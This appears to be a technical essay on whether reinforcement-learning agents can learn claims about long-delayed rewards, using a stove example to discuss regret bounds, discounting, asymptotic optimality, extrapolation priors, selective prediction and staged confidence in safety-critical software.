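Even for the claim that gold appears after 50 touches, the bound becomes useful only at around 10^12 turns, although 51 touches would show whether it is true. The bound is so loose because it covers every environment with 51 states and a diameter of 50, not just stoves. It still goes to zero, while the bound for T/2 touches keeps growing.

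Proving that no policy can learn a claim requires a lower bound, such as the one from the two-world proof. An empty upper bound doesn't prove this, because learnable claims can have one too. For gold after √T touches, D and S are both about √T and the bound is empty, but the √T + 1 touches of the earlier trial are enough to learn the claim.

Jaksch and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is an environment with S states, A actions and diameter D on which its expected regret over T turns is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT), if S and A are at least 10, T is at least DSA, and D is not too small. When D = T/(SA), this lower bound equals 0.015T. With ten states and ten actions, that diameter is only 1% of the agent's lifetime. So if the diameter grows in proportion to the lifetime, every algorithm has environments on which its expected regret per turn stays above zero, even if the number of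 states stays at ten.

In the environments behind this bound, the agent keeps returning to states with zero reward. In those states, each action worth trying has about a 4/D chance per turn of leading to a state with a reward of 1, except that one action in one of the states has a slightly higher chance. Each attempt takes about D/4 turns, so the agent's lifetime is too short to identify the better action reliably.

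Later work has sharpened these results, but the bounds still depend on the diameter. The algorithm in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) has regret that matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) studies regret that grows like log T in a fixed environment, and its bound on the constant in front of log T contains D³.

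The most relevant variation is Bartlett and Tewari's algorithm from *REGAL* (2012), which replaces the diameter with the span, which is sometimes much smaller. The span is the most that an agent following the best policy could gain in total reward by starting from a better state. In the gold world, an agent whose stove already gives gold is T/2 turns ahead of one with a cold stove, so with rewards between 0 and 1 the span is T/2, the same as the diameter. In the ordinary world the span is zero, because the agent can do as well as possible from any state by leaving the stove alone.

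Jaksch and colleagues point out that the bound for this algorithm holds only if the learner knows an upper limit on the span. In the stove example, knowing that the span is below T/2 would mean knowing that the claim is false.

UCRL2 has no such information, and Jaksch and colleagues explain that it fails to find the best policy when its list of states includes one that no policy can reach. This is because the algorithm assumes that the unreachable state pays the maximum reward and that every other state has a small chance of leading to it. An agent running UCRL2 at an ordinary stove, with a gold state on its list, could keep looking for the gold indefinitely.

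### What "no traps" has to mean

Kosoy wrote, in discussing what infra-Bayesian agents can learn, that something like "there are no traps" is clearly a sufficient condition for learnability. Kosoy's simplest example is a finite set of hypotheses under which time is divided into episodes and nothing carries over between them. The agent can pick a hypothesis for each episode, follow the best policy for it, and keep track of which hypotheses lead to high rewards.

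This would work if the stove's count reset every 100 turns, because the agent could test "gold after 50 touches" in one episode and use the answer in the others. But if the gold comes after T/2 touches, the count has to carry over for half the agent's life, so the only episode long enough is the whole life.

Appel and Kosoy's regret bound for robust problems with episodes shows this limit explicitly. For K episodes of H turns each, the total regret is at most of order H · √(S³AK), up to logarithmic factors, with rewards scaled so that an episode is worth about 1. Since the agent can't lose much more than K, the bound is useful only if the number of episodes is well above H². If the agent's life is a single episode, K is 1 and H is T, and the bound is larger than the most the agent could lose, so it guarantees nothing.

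No policy can learn the pair of worlds in the original stove example, without the cooling, even though the example has no traps in the usual sense. The example even satisfies Matolcsi's looser condition that no short mistake should cause too much loss. With G = 3, the agent loses at most 3 for each turn it wastes in the gold world and 1 for each burn in the ordinary world.

For Kosoy's remark to cover hypotheses that change with the agent's lifetime, "no traps" must include a condition on time. The agent must be able to reach the best part of its world from anywhere, in a number of turns whose share of its lifetime shrinks toward zero as the lifetime grows.

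This condition is sufficient for two deterministic hypotheses, at least if both worlds are communicating. Suppose each world has diameter at most D and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent starts with the hypothesis that predicts the higher long-run average reward. It follows the best policy for that hypothesis in blocks of √(DT) turns and checks the total reward from each block. If the hypothesis is true, this total can fall short of the predicted average times the block length by only a small multiple of D. If the shortfall is larger, the hypothesis is false and the agent switches permanently to the other one.

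The agent loses at most one bad block, plus an amount of order D in each of about √(T/D) other blocks. Its total regret is therefore of order √(DT), or √(D/T) per turn. For gold after √T touches on the cooling stove, D is √T, and the regret per turn falls at least as fast as T^(−1/4). For gold after T/2 touches, D/T is 1/2 however long the agent lives, and the first block would take up 71% of its life.

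## Agents whose horizon grows as they age

So far, giving an agent more time has meant giving it a longer life and judging that life as a whole from its first turn. Another option is to keep the discount factor fixed and let the agent act forever. An agent with γ = 0.999 starts out caring mostly about its first 1,000 turns, but it will still be acting on turn one million. By then, 500 burns make up only 0.05% of its turns, so testing "gold after 500 touches" seems like a small sacrifice.

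### Two ways to give an agent more time

In a discussion under Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Kosoy explained why the limit in which γ goes to 1 is preferable. If an agent mostly cares about the next thousand years, its success a million years from now matters little. A policy that acts at random for 10,000 turns and perfectly ever after looks flawless as time goes to infinity. But with γ = 0.999, everything after turn 10,000 carries 0.0045% of the total weight, so by the agent's own standard this policy is hardly better than acting at random forever.

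Abram Demski took Kosoy to mean that steeper discounting is always worse. Kosoy answered that the interesting agents start out ignorant and have to learn, and that an agent with a steep discount has no time for that.

A designer may not know the discount factor in advance. Kosoy calls an algorithm *anytime* if it doesn't use the discount factor but has a guarantee that depends on it. A *semi-anytime* algorithm receives a lower bound on the discount factor, and its guarantee improves as the bound rises. Kosoy says anytime algorithms are impossible in some settings, such as delegative reinforcement learning, where the agent can hand decisions to an adviser.

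The √T trial becomes semi-anytime if the agent uses a lower bound on its lifetime in place of T. In an anytime version, the agent touches the stove on turns 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on until it finds gold, and on every turn after that. If there is no gold, this version does about as well as the √T trial. If gold comes after 50 touches, the agent finds it only on turn 2,601. With G = 3, the agent loses 7,650 in total from this delay, or 0.77 per turn at T = 10,000 and 0.008 at T = 1,000,000. It would have lost nothing in either case with the √T trial, but it would have needed to know T.

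### How far ahead an agent looks

The case for letting time go to infinity is stronger if the agent becomes more patient with age. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) allow any discount function that gives each turn a weight, as long as the weights have a finite sum and there is always a later turn with positive weight. They think a designer should be free to choose a growing horizon, since people also generally become less short-sighted as they grow older. A turn's weight doesn't change as the agent ages, so ageing gives the agent no reason to abandon its earlier plans.

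At age t, the agent's remaining stake is the sum of the weights from turn t onwards. The *effective horizon* for a share p is the smallest number of turns, starting with turn t, whose weights add up to at least a share p of that stake. If rewards are between 0 and 1, events after those turns can change the agent's remaining value by at most 1−p. The next table gives the effective horizon for half the stake. Its middle row uses a discount function from *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016).

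| Weight of turn t | At age 100 | At age 10,000 | At age 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999^t | 693 | 693 | 693 |
| e^(−√t)/√t | about 14 | about 139 | about 1,387 |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The last row follows from 1/(t(t+1)) = 1/t − 1/(t+1). The weights from turn t onwards add up to 1/t, and those from turn 2t onwards add up to 1/(2t), so the next t turns carry exactly half of the remaining weight. At every age t, the agent therefore has as much to gain or lose in the next t turns, a period as long as its past, as in all the turns after them.

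Lattimore and Hutter define two standards for such agents. Let the gap at turn t be the best value achievable from the agent's current history minus the value of its policy from there, divided by the remaining stake. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* for a class of environments if the gap goes to zero in every environment in the class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, the average gap over turns 1 to n goes to zero as n grows. A weakly optimal agent may therefore keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of turns with such mistakes goes to zero.

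Both standards measure from the agent's current position, so they excuse an agent that has already walked into hell.

### A reward that unlocks after a long run

Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 8 covers all deterministic environments that a computer program can simulate. Its first part rules out strong optimality for every computable discount function. The proof uses two actions, "up" and "down". In one environment, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives a reward of 0.

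Suppose a policy is strongly optimal and never randomises. If it plays down continuously until it has used up a quarter of its stake, its value at the start of that run is at most 3/8, whereas playing up would give it 1/2. Strong optimality allows this only finitely often, so after some age the policy never completes such a run.

A second world is identical up to that age. After that, playing *down* without a break for the quarter-stake horizon (288 turns at γ = 0.999) unlocks a reward of 1 for every later *down*. The policy never completes such a run, so its observations never distinguish the second world from the first, and its value stays at or below 1/2. An agent that played only *down* from that age on would get at least 3/4.

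This is the two-world proof with one change. The waiting time is now fixed under standard geometric discounting (weights γ^t), but the unlocking starts only at an age chosen based on the policy. An agent that tested the stove thoroughly early in its life still can't rule out that the stove will work later.

The third part of the theorem uses the discount 1/(t(t+1)) and rules out weak optimality as well. Up gives a reward of 1/2 as before, and down now gives 1/4, so exploring loses less per turn. To unlock the reward of 1, the agent must play down from some turn t through turn 2t. That run carries half of the remaining discount weight, so the agent's value at the start of the run is about 1/8 below optimal, and the average gap over turns 1 to 2t is at least 1/64. A policy that makes such runs infinitely often can't bring the average gap to zero, so a weakly optimal policy must eventually stop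 making them. It then misses the reward in a world where a later run would have worked. In that world, playing down forever gives at least 5/8, while the policy gets no more than 1/2.

Under geometric discounting, the run stays short while the agent's past gets longer. A run of 288 turns at age one million is 0.03% of the agent's time so far, so it barely changes the average.

### What geometric discounting allows, and its price

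Lattimore and Hutter use this to build a weakly optimal policy for geometric discounting. They list all the environments in the class. Most of the time, the agent follows the best policy for the first environment on the list that fits everything it has seen. At each turn k, it also has a 1/k chance of starting a burst of exploration, in which it chooses between the two actions by coin toss for log k turns. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, but they also become so rare that the fraction of time the agent spends in them goes to zero.

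In its first million turns, the agent explores for about 95 turns in total, in bursts of at most 14 turns. The bursts don't reach 288 turns until the agent is about 10^125 turns old. Even then, the chance that 288 coin tosses all come up "down" is one in 5 × 10^86. The theorem is correct, but it has no implications for any age that an agent with γ = 0.999 would care about at the start of its life.

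The policy also isn't computable, because no program can always find the first environment on the list that fits the history. The second part of Theorem 8 shows that no weakly optimal policy for this class is computable. Given any computable policy without randomness, we can write a program for an environment that predicts the policy's action each turn, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for the other. The policy therefore gets 0 every turn, though it could have gotten 1 by choosing the other action.

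A designer who only needs to handle stoves can avoid this drawback. Lattimore and Hutter note that their policy needs only a random number generator if a program can list the class and every environment in it is computable. The class containing "never gold" and "gold after n touches" for every n meets both conditions.

### Deciding again at every turn

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, constructed an agent called Inq that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. This is consistent with the first part of Theorem 8, because that proof assumes a policy that never randomises, and Inq randomises. The result for Inq also requires a *bounded horizon*, meaning that for every share p below 1, some fixed number of upcoming turns holds at least that share of the stake at every age. Geometric discounting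 satisfies this.

Inq starts with a prior over environments. For each length m, it finds the m-turn plan that it expects to change its beliefs the most. It follows such a plan with a probability proportional to the expected change, capped at 1/(m²(m+1)), and otherwise takes the action it expects to earn the most reward. It chooses again each turn whether to continue the plan, so completing m turns of exploration takes m separate choices.

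Inq avoids the argument about runs of down because it randomises. An agent that never randomises is certain to complete a run once it starts one, so its value falls at once. Inq is very likely to give up on the next turn, even mid-run, so its expected value stays close to the best. It can still complete runs infinitely often if it needs to, because the probability of completing one can go to zero slowly enough. Its prior leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so its total exploration probability goes to zero, but a plan that is still expected to yield information keeps some chance of being carried out.

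For a plan of 288 turns, the cap is about one in 24 million per turn, so Inq completes a given attempt through that plan with a probability of at most 10^−2125. Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Inq in grid worlds with a planning horizon of six turns. The approximate version did about as well as two other exploring agents on a 10 × 10 grid, and better than one of them on a 20 × 20 grid. Those results support Inq's way of exploring over short horizons, but they don't bear on claims that take hundreds of turns to test.

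Leike and colleagues show how commitment can go wrong using Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for it for one effective horizon, and then draws again. In their example, a two-step path might lead to a better reward from some unknown date onwards. Whenever the agent takes the first step, it is committed to taking the second. At γ = 0.999, its value then falls at least 0.0005 short of the optimal value. This shortfall recurs forever and never shrinks, so Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal.

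### When the horizon has no bound

Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq's guarantee fails without a bounded horizon. Their proof shows that Inq's predictions about the next k turns become accurate for any fixed k. If the horizon grows, the agent needs accurate predictions over increasingly long periods, and its horizon may grow faster than its knowledge. They "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

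The third part of Theorem 8 doesn't settle this, because it also assumes that the policy never randomises. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is optimal *in mean* for every countable class, however fast the horizon grows. Optimality in mean requires only that the expected gap goes to zero, so the agent may still make disastrous mistakes if their probability goes to zero.

A simple policy shows how that is possible with the discount 1/(t(t+1)). It divides the agent's life into stretches that start at ages 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. At the start of the nth stretch, the agent commits with probability 1/n to playing down until the stretch ends. Because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent almost surely plays down for infinitely many whole stretches and finds any reward that doing so unlocks. Its chance of exploring at a given age goes to zero as it gets older, so in the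 plain world it is optimal in mean. But each stretch spent playing down lowers its average by a fixed amount, so it isn't weakly optimal.

Letting the agent change its mind partway through a stretch fixes this too. The nth stretch is divided into K equal blocks. Before each block, the agent either chooses to play down for that block, with probability n^(−1/K), or returns to up for the rest of the stretch. It still plays down for the whole stretch with probability 1/n. If K grows like √(ln n), both the chance of continuing at each block and the share of the stake that one block covers go to zero, so the gap in the plain world does too. The policy is therefore strongly optimal for the plain world and all its unlocking variants, even though the horizon grows in proportion to age.

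So patience alone doesn't make these worlds unlearnable in the limit. Cohen and colleagues' suspicion may still be right for all computable environments, where the reward might depend on any one of 2^t sequences of actions instead of a plain run. The limit is also even further away than before, since K doesn't reach 4 until the agent is more than 10^2400 turns old.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, still list Inq's guarantee as limited to geometric or similar discounting. Their main result is that, if no course of action brings close to the maximum reward forever, any event will, with probability 1, either happen to a strongly optimal agent or become permanently inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which they call incapacitated.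 To be sure of missing nothing, the agent has to keep trying everything, including actions that could harm or destroy it.

### How quickly the world forgives mistakes

Asymptotic optimality does not limit the reward an agent loses along the way. Leike and colleagues show when it also implies that undiscounted regret per turn goes to zero. One condition is *recoverability*, which is defined by comparing two agents. One follows the best policy from the start, and the other follows the worst policy for t−1 turns before switching to the best. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values from turn t onwards goes to zero as t grows.

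Suppose every mistake in an environment takes ten turns to correct. With γ = 0.999, those ten turns carry 1% of the total weight on future rewards at every age, so the environment isn't recoverable. With the discount 1/(t(t+1)), they carry 1% at age 1,000 but only 0.001% at age one million. Any growing horizon shrinks this share. If the horizon grows without limit, an environment is recoverable whenever it has finitely many hidden states and the agent can always get back to the states that matter.

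The theorem also requires the agent's horizon to grow more slowly than its age. Otherwise the agent may, infinitely often, spend a fixed share of its current horizon exploring, and each time add a loss proportional to its age. Weak optimality imposes a similar limit. Leike and colleagues report that BayesExp, an agent that explores in bursts chosen for the information it expects to gain, is weakly optimal in random environments if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

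A designer who wants both guarantees therefore has reason to choose something like e^(−√t)/√t. Its half-stake horizon grows without limit but shrinks as a share of the agent's age, from 14% at turn 100 to 0.14% at turn one million.

No discount function makes the unlocking worlds recoverable. In the first of these worlds, an agent that has already unlocked the reward gets 1 per turn from then on. An agent that has always played up can get only about 3/4 of that, because the run needed to unlock the reward still takes a quarter of its stake. The difference never shrinks, because the horizon sets the run's length.

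*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also notes that without recoverability, even the best policy for the discounted rewards can have undiscounted regret that grows in proportion to time. Suppose, for example, that a stove burns the agent for 5,000 touches and then gives gold. With γ = 0.999 and G = 3, less than 1% of the agent's total discount weight falls after the burns. Even an agent that knows about the gold should therefore never touch the stove, so it misses 3 per turn forever.

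Under the other two discount functions, the same agent would wait and then start touching. The best time to start is when a turn of gold 5,000 turns away, counted as 4 (a reward of 3 plus the burn it replaces), first outweighs a burn now. That happens at age 5,000 with 1/(t(t+1)) and at about age 3.25 million with e^(−√t)/√t. So the discount function determines whether a known delayed reward is worth pursuing, and at what age, even when the agent has nothing to learn.

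### Changing policy once per horizon

One participant in an online discussion proposed a way to extend bandit guarantees to such agents. The agent treats whole policies as levers. It follows one policy, adds up the reward, and uses a bandit algorithm to pick the next. Each turn, it keeps its current policy with probability γ and switches with probability 1−γ. A policy is still running after k turns with probability γ^k, so its total undiscounted reward equals, on average, its discounted value. At γ = 0.999, the agent switches about once every 1,000 turns, or once per horizon.

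The method resembles learning over many episodes, except that the world doesn't reset between them. This helps with the stove, because touches in one trial still count in the next. If gold comes after 500 touches, a single trial of "always touch" has a 61% chance of lasting long enough to reach it. Such a trial takes up about 0.1% of a million turns.

Another participant objected that an agent that explores for the rest of its horizon is, by definition, exploring for most of the time it cares about. At the first turn, the agent places 63% of the weight on the first 1,000 turns, so a trial of that length loses most of what the agent then has at stake, even though it looks negligible over a million turns.

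The first participant replied that the guarantee concerns a turn chosen uniformly at random between 0 and t. The amount the agent could expect to gain by switching to another policy at that turn goes to zero as t grows. Every turn is equally likely to be chosen, so a bad first horizon hardly affects the result. The proposer conceded that this standard is much too weak for an agent that people would want to rely on, because learning would take far too long. Such an agent would have to do well within its first horizon, which the proposer thought would require a more sophisticated model.

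## Looking for evidence cheaper than the full test

An agent that has to do well within its first horizon can't spend half of it on a single test. The proof that no policy can learn the stove claim assumes that the agent can get evidence only by touching the stove, so it doesn't cover an agent with other sources of evidence. Such an agent might extrapolate from what it has already seen, or let others do part of the testing.

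### Betting that a pattern will last

Suppose a lever has released seeds on each of a bird's first n steps, and the claim is that it will go on doing so. The oldest way to extrapolate is Laplace's rule. It assumes that every step succeeds with the same unknown probability, independently of the others, and that at the start all values of this probability between 0 and 1 are equally likely. As Hutter (2007) shows in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, the chance that the next m steps all succeed is then

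(n+1)/(n+m+1).

For a single step, this quickly gets close to 1. Laplace believed that the sun had risen for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the chance that it would fail to rise the next day at one in 1,826,215. But the same rule gives only about a 50% chance that it will rise every day for another 5,000 years. When m equals n, the formula gives 52% after ten successes and 50.02% after 1,000. A longer record doesn't help, because the period being predicted grows with it. A record of n successes suggests a failure rate of around 1/n, and at that rate another n steps contain about one failure.

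If the claim covers the bird's whole life of T turns, the chance that it holds is (n+1)/(T+1), which is roughly the share of its life it has already lived. To be 90% sure that the lever will never fail, the bird must be 90% of the way through its life. Hutter objects that scientists don't reason like this, because they firmly believe that all ravens are black though they have seen only a tiny fraction of them.

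Without a prior, the agent needs even more evidence. If the failure rate is p per turn, the chance of n turns without a failure is (1−p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So n clean turns rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. To have at least a 95% chance of getting through T more turns, the agent needs a failure rate below about 0.051/T, and showing that with 95% confidence takes about 58T clean turns. An agent with 1,000 turns ahead would need about 58,000 clean turns.

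Hutter attributes the problem to the uniform prior, which gives zero probability to the hypothesis that the lever never fails because that hypothesis is a single point in a continuous range. No evidence can raise a probability of zero. The remedy is to put half of the prior on that point and spread the other half evenly over the range. After n successes, the probability that the lever never fails is then (n+1)/(n+2). The next table compares the three approaches for an agent that wants 1,000 more turns without a failure.

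| Clean turns so far | Chance under the uniform prior | Lowest chance not ruled out at 95% confidence | Chance with half the prior on "never fails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | almost 0 | 99.1% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 5% | 99.95% |
| 19,000 | 95% | 85% | 99.9997% |
| 58,400 | 98% | 95% | 99.99997% |

The same remedy works for the stove if the prior is favourable. The earlier prior gives probability 1/2 to "never gold" and spreads the rest so that, if there is gold, the chance that it takes N or more touches is 1/N. After n burns, the probability of "never gold" is (n+1)/(n+2), which is about 99% after 99 burns. The agent becomes this confident only because the prior made late gold unlikely from the start. If the other half of the prior is on "gold after T/2 touches" instead, the agent gains no confidence until the test is complete.

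The bird doesn't always need this much confidence. If it can change levers after the first failure, it loses only one seed when its forecast is wrong. Confidence about a long period matters when a single failure would be a disaster, or when the agent has to commit in advance.

### Runs that keep getting longer

Every column of the table assumes independent turns with a fixed failure rate. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) gives a simple sequence that has no fixed rate: one good turn, two bad, four good, eight bad, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The share of good turns so far swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. After the run of 4,096 good turns, Laplace's rule gives the next turn a 67% chance of being good, but the next 8,192 turns are all bad. By the end of that run the estimate has fallen to 33%, and the next 16,384 turns are all good. An agent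 using this rule keeps making these errors indefinitely, and each lasts longer than the one before.

The sequence also breaks every law with a fixed window. Matolcsi's example requires at least 35 good observations in every 100 turns. It fails at turn 193, when 66 of the last 100 observations are bad. A law with a window of 10,000 turns would also fail, but later.

This can happen even if runs don't double in length. In another of Hutter's sequences, they have lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. The share of good turns settles at 1/2, but turns 4,951 to 5,050 are all bad. At the start of a very long run, the discounted future of an agent with γ = 0.999 is almost entirely good or almost entirely bad, depending on the run, however steady the overall average is.

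### A law about the running average

Such sequences rule out using fixed windows to define the average loss in a law, and Matolcsi's only alternative put γ into the law. Another option seems to be a law that fixes two numbers, N and c, and requires that the *running average*, the average loss over all turns so far, never exceed c from turn N on.

This law limits the agent's discounted loss at every long lifetime, although it doesn't mention γ. The derivation is our own, but its main step is an identity that Hutter uses to compare average and discounted rewards. Let A_j be the average loss over the first j turns. The weight of turn t can be written as

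γ^t = (1−γ)(γ^t + γ^(t+1) + γ^(t+2) + …).

If we substitute this into the formula for the total loss L and reorder the terms, we get

L = Σ w_j A_j, summed over j = 1, 2, 3, …, where w_j = (1−γ)² · j · γ^(j−1).

The weights w_j are positive and add up to 1, so the discounted loss is a weighted mean of running averages. The largest weights belong to averages over about one lifetime. Under the law, A_j is at most c for every j from N on. The earlier averages are at most 1, and their weights add up to less than (N(1−γ))²/2. Therefore

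L ≤ c + (N(1−γ))²/2.

With N = 100, the loss is at most c + 0.005 at γ = 0.999 and c + 0.00005 at γ = 0.9999.

If a bad turn causes a loss of 1 and a good turn causes none, the doubling runs satisfy a law of this kind with c = 2/3 and N = 1, because their running average loss never exceeds 2/3. The bound is loose, since the discounted loss is close to 1/2 at every long lifetime, but it holds even though every fixed window fails.

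An agent could then have laws under which the stove always burns and everything else has a running average of at most c, for many values of c and N. This would make touching the stove in mild weather count as regret, as the original average-loss law was meant to.

Keeping track of what Murphy may do next requires unbounded memory, because it depends on how much of the allowance is unused, and this amount can grow without limit. With c = 0.6, for instance, after 1,000 turns without any loss, Murphy can cause a loss of 1 on each of the next 1,500 turns. A finite set of states can't track the unused allowance, so Kosoy's theorem about laws with finitely many states doesn't apply.

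The bound on L therefore doesn't show that a class of such laws is learnable. The agent can discard a false law as soon as the running average exceeds c after turn N, and for a fixed N this may happen early in a long life. But the agent also has to act well while several of these laws still fit the evidence and Murphy is holding back losses for later. And if the class contains every value of N, then however long the agent lives, some of the laws constrain nothing until its life is almost over, which is the same difficulty that "gold after n touches" raised.

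### Forecasters who choose the question

Some forecasting methods work without any assumption about the pattern, as long as the forecaster can choose what to forecast. Drucker (2011) introduces the idea in *High-Confidence Predictions under Adversarial Uncertainty* with a frog that needs one minute to cross a road. The frog knows that at most one car will ever pass, but not when, so any particular minute it settles on could be the one when the car comes. If it instead picks one of the first 100 minutes at random, its risk of being hit is at most 1%, no matter when the car comes.

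Drucker then uses randomness to predict averages. *A Theory of Selective Prediction* (Qiao and Valiant, 2019) gives a shorter proof and extends the result. Someone fixes any sequence of n numbers between 0 and 1 in advance. The forecaster sees the numbers one at a time and must predict, exactly once, the average of the next w numbers. It chooses both w and when to predict.

Suppose the sequence has length n = 2^k. The forecaster picks one of the k block lengths 2, 4, 8, …, 2^k at random, divides the sequence into blocks of that length, and picks one block at random. It observes the first half of that block and predicts that the second half will have the same average. For every sequence, the expected squared error is at most 1/k = 1/log₂ n.

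The method works because no sequence can vary a lot at every scale. If we start with the whole sequence and repeatedly toss a coin to decide which half to keep, one number is left after k steps. Each step moves the average of what remains up or down by half the difference between the averages of the two halves. These moves are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up to the variance of a number picked at random from the sequence, which is at most 1/4. At a randomly chosen step, the expected square of the move is therefore at most 1/(4k). The difference between the halves is twice the move, so its expected square is at most 1/k.

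The error shrinks very slowly. With about a million numbers, the bound is 0.05, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.22. To reduce the typical error to 0.1, the forecaster needs 2^100 numbers, or about 10^30. For a forecast that is within 0.1 of the truth with 90% probability, Drucker's proof uses a sequence of 2^4000 numbers. Qiao and Valiant prove that no method can beat 1/log n by more than a constant factor.

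Even so, on the doubling runs, the method's forecast is almost exactly right about 90% of the time over about a million turns, because most blocks lie inside a single run. The rest of the time, the block starts at the beginning of the sequence, and the forecast is off by about 2/3.

All this depends on the forecaster being free to choose both when to predict and how long a window to predict over. Qiao and Valiant consider a forecaster that always predicts at the same time, one that always uses the same window length, and one that must predict the average of all the remaining numbers. For each of these forecasters, and for every sequence length, some sequence of 0s and 1s makes the expected squared error at least 1/64.

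In *Online Prediction with Limited Selectivity*, Liu and Qiao (2025) restrict when a forecast may begin. If the allowed starting points divide the sequence into blocks of lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the worst-case error again stays above 1/64. They prove this by filling each block with all 0s or all 1s, chosen by coin toss. Whenever the forecaster begins, at least a quarter of its window falls inside a single block that it hasn't seen yet. But with blocks of equal length, the error still goes to zero as the number of blocks grows.

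The agent at the stove has no such freedom. Suppose it has 1,024 turns and touches the stove on every one, getting burned (0) for the first half of its life and receiving gold (1) for the second. The method has ten block lengths to choose from. At nine of them, every block is all burns or all gold, so the forecast is exactly right. At the tenth, the block is the agent's whole life, and the method watches 512 burns and predicts 512 more. The method is right 90% of the time, but the forecast it gets wrong is the only one that could help the agent decide whether to touch the stove. The agent needs a forecast for the whole of its remaining life, which is one of the cases where Qiao and Valiant show that no method works.

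The method also assumes that watching is free and doesn't change the sequence, and neither holds for the stove.

In *Exponential Weights Algorithms for Selective Learning*, Qiao and Valiant (2021) let the forecaster choose a model instead of a number. The forecaster picks a moment, a window and one of M models, and uses the model to label the data in the window. Its expected loss exceeds that of the best model for that window by at most an amount of order

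(log log M + log log n)/log n.

Squaring the number of models adds only a constant to the numerator, and a labelled example shows how every model would have done on it, including those the forecaster didn't use. Choosing among a vast number of policies this way is harder, because an agent can't learn from a burn what it would have received under a policy that had touched the stove 400 more times.

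### Restarts and copies

If the full test takes up too much of one life, an agent with several lives might run it once and use the result in the rest. Suppose a designer runs the agent for 100 lives of 1,000 turns each, and restarts the world after each life but keeps the agent's memory. The stove gives gold after 500 touches in every life, or in none. The agent runs the full test in its first life and knows what to do in the other 99. If there is no gold, the 501 burns take up about 0.5% of its 100,000 turns. Restarts even make heaven and hell learnable, because an agent that lands in hell in its first life can go the other way in the next.

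Restarts help because the claim is about a single life and stays the same from one life to the next. If the gold took half of the total turns across all lives, restarts would help no more than dividing time into episodes did.

Running copies at the same time speeds up the test if their touches add up. If 100 copies share one stove and all their touches count toward the same total, they reach 500 touches in five turns, with five burns each. One more touch then shows whether there is gold.

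Copies of the agent can hardly help one another if each has its own stove. One copy can run the test and report the result on turn 501, but copies that have waited for the report have only 499 turns left and would need 500 burns to reach the gold, so the result is useful only to copies whose lives begin later. The copies can, however, replace the die that minimised worst-case regret in the two-world proof by splitting into two groups. With 99 copies and G = 3, 66 of them can run the test while 33 stay away. Their average regret is then about 1/3 per turn in either world and no longer depends on luck.

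Aircraft fleets grow over time, so later flights can benefit from earlier ones. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) considers how to justify certifying the software of a new aircraft type. The type may make 100 million to a billion flights over its lifetime, but flight tests before certification may provide only about 1,000. By 2014, the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights. Under Laplace's rule, 1,000 test flights without a failure would give about a 0.0016% chance that the next 62 million also have none.

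The proposed answer is that certifiers initially need enough confidence only for perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than for the type's whole lifetime. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports a claim about the next six months and a larger fleet, and so on.

Dividing the claim into stages doesn't help under Laplace's uniform prior, because the aircraft has only a 50% chance of completing each doubling of its record without a failure, and it takes about 16 doublings to get from 1,000 flights to 62 million. The argument also needs some confidence that the software has no faults at all, based on how the developers built and checked it. This confidence plays the same role as the prior probability that Hutter puts on "never fails". The stages also limit the harm, since few people fly on the aircraft while its record is short.

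Researchers have applied the same idea, called "confidence bootstrapping", to self-driving cars. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a process in which each stage of deployment depends on a cautious lower bound for the chance of operating without failure for a limited period ahead, and safe operation then tightens the predictions for later stages.

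Evidence from one copy supports a claim about another only if the two are alike in the relevant way. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example for a vehicle that moves to a new driving context. Confidence in its safety starts at 0.8. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new context, it rises to 0.844 without a record from the old context, or to about 0.899 if the vehicle also completed 1,000 failure-free scenarios there. A longer record in the old context adds almost nothing. The old record counts only because the calculation assumes, with a confidence of 0.9, that the new context is no worse than the old. Separate evidence supports that assumption by showing that adverse scenarios are less common in the new context (9% instead of 14%). For copies with separate stoves, the corresponding assumption is that the stoves work alike, which cannot be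 established by burns on one stove, however many there are.

### Mentors who have already paid

A mentor that has run the test, or learned the result from someone who did, can report it to the agent. Unlike a burn, a report of gold is more likely if there is gold than if there isn't. Suppose the agent gives the gold claim a probability of 10%, and the mentor reports gold with a probability of 99% if there is gold and 1% if there isn't. A report of gold then raises the agent's probability to 92% without any burns. This works only if the mentor's report depends on the truth.

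*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies mentors that take control instead of making reports. The agent is a variant of AIXI, an ideal agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Neither AIXI nor this variant is computable. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore sees little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose.

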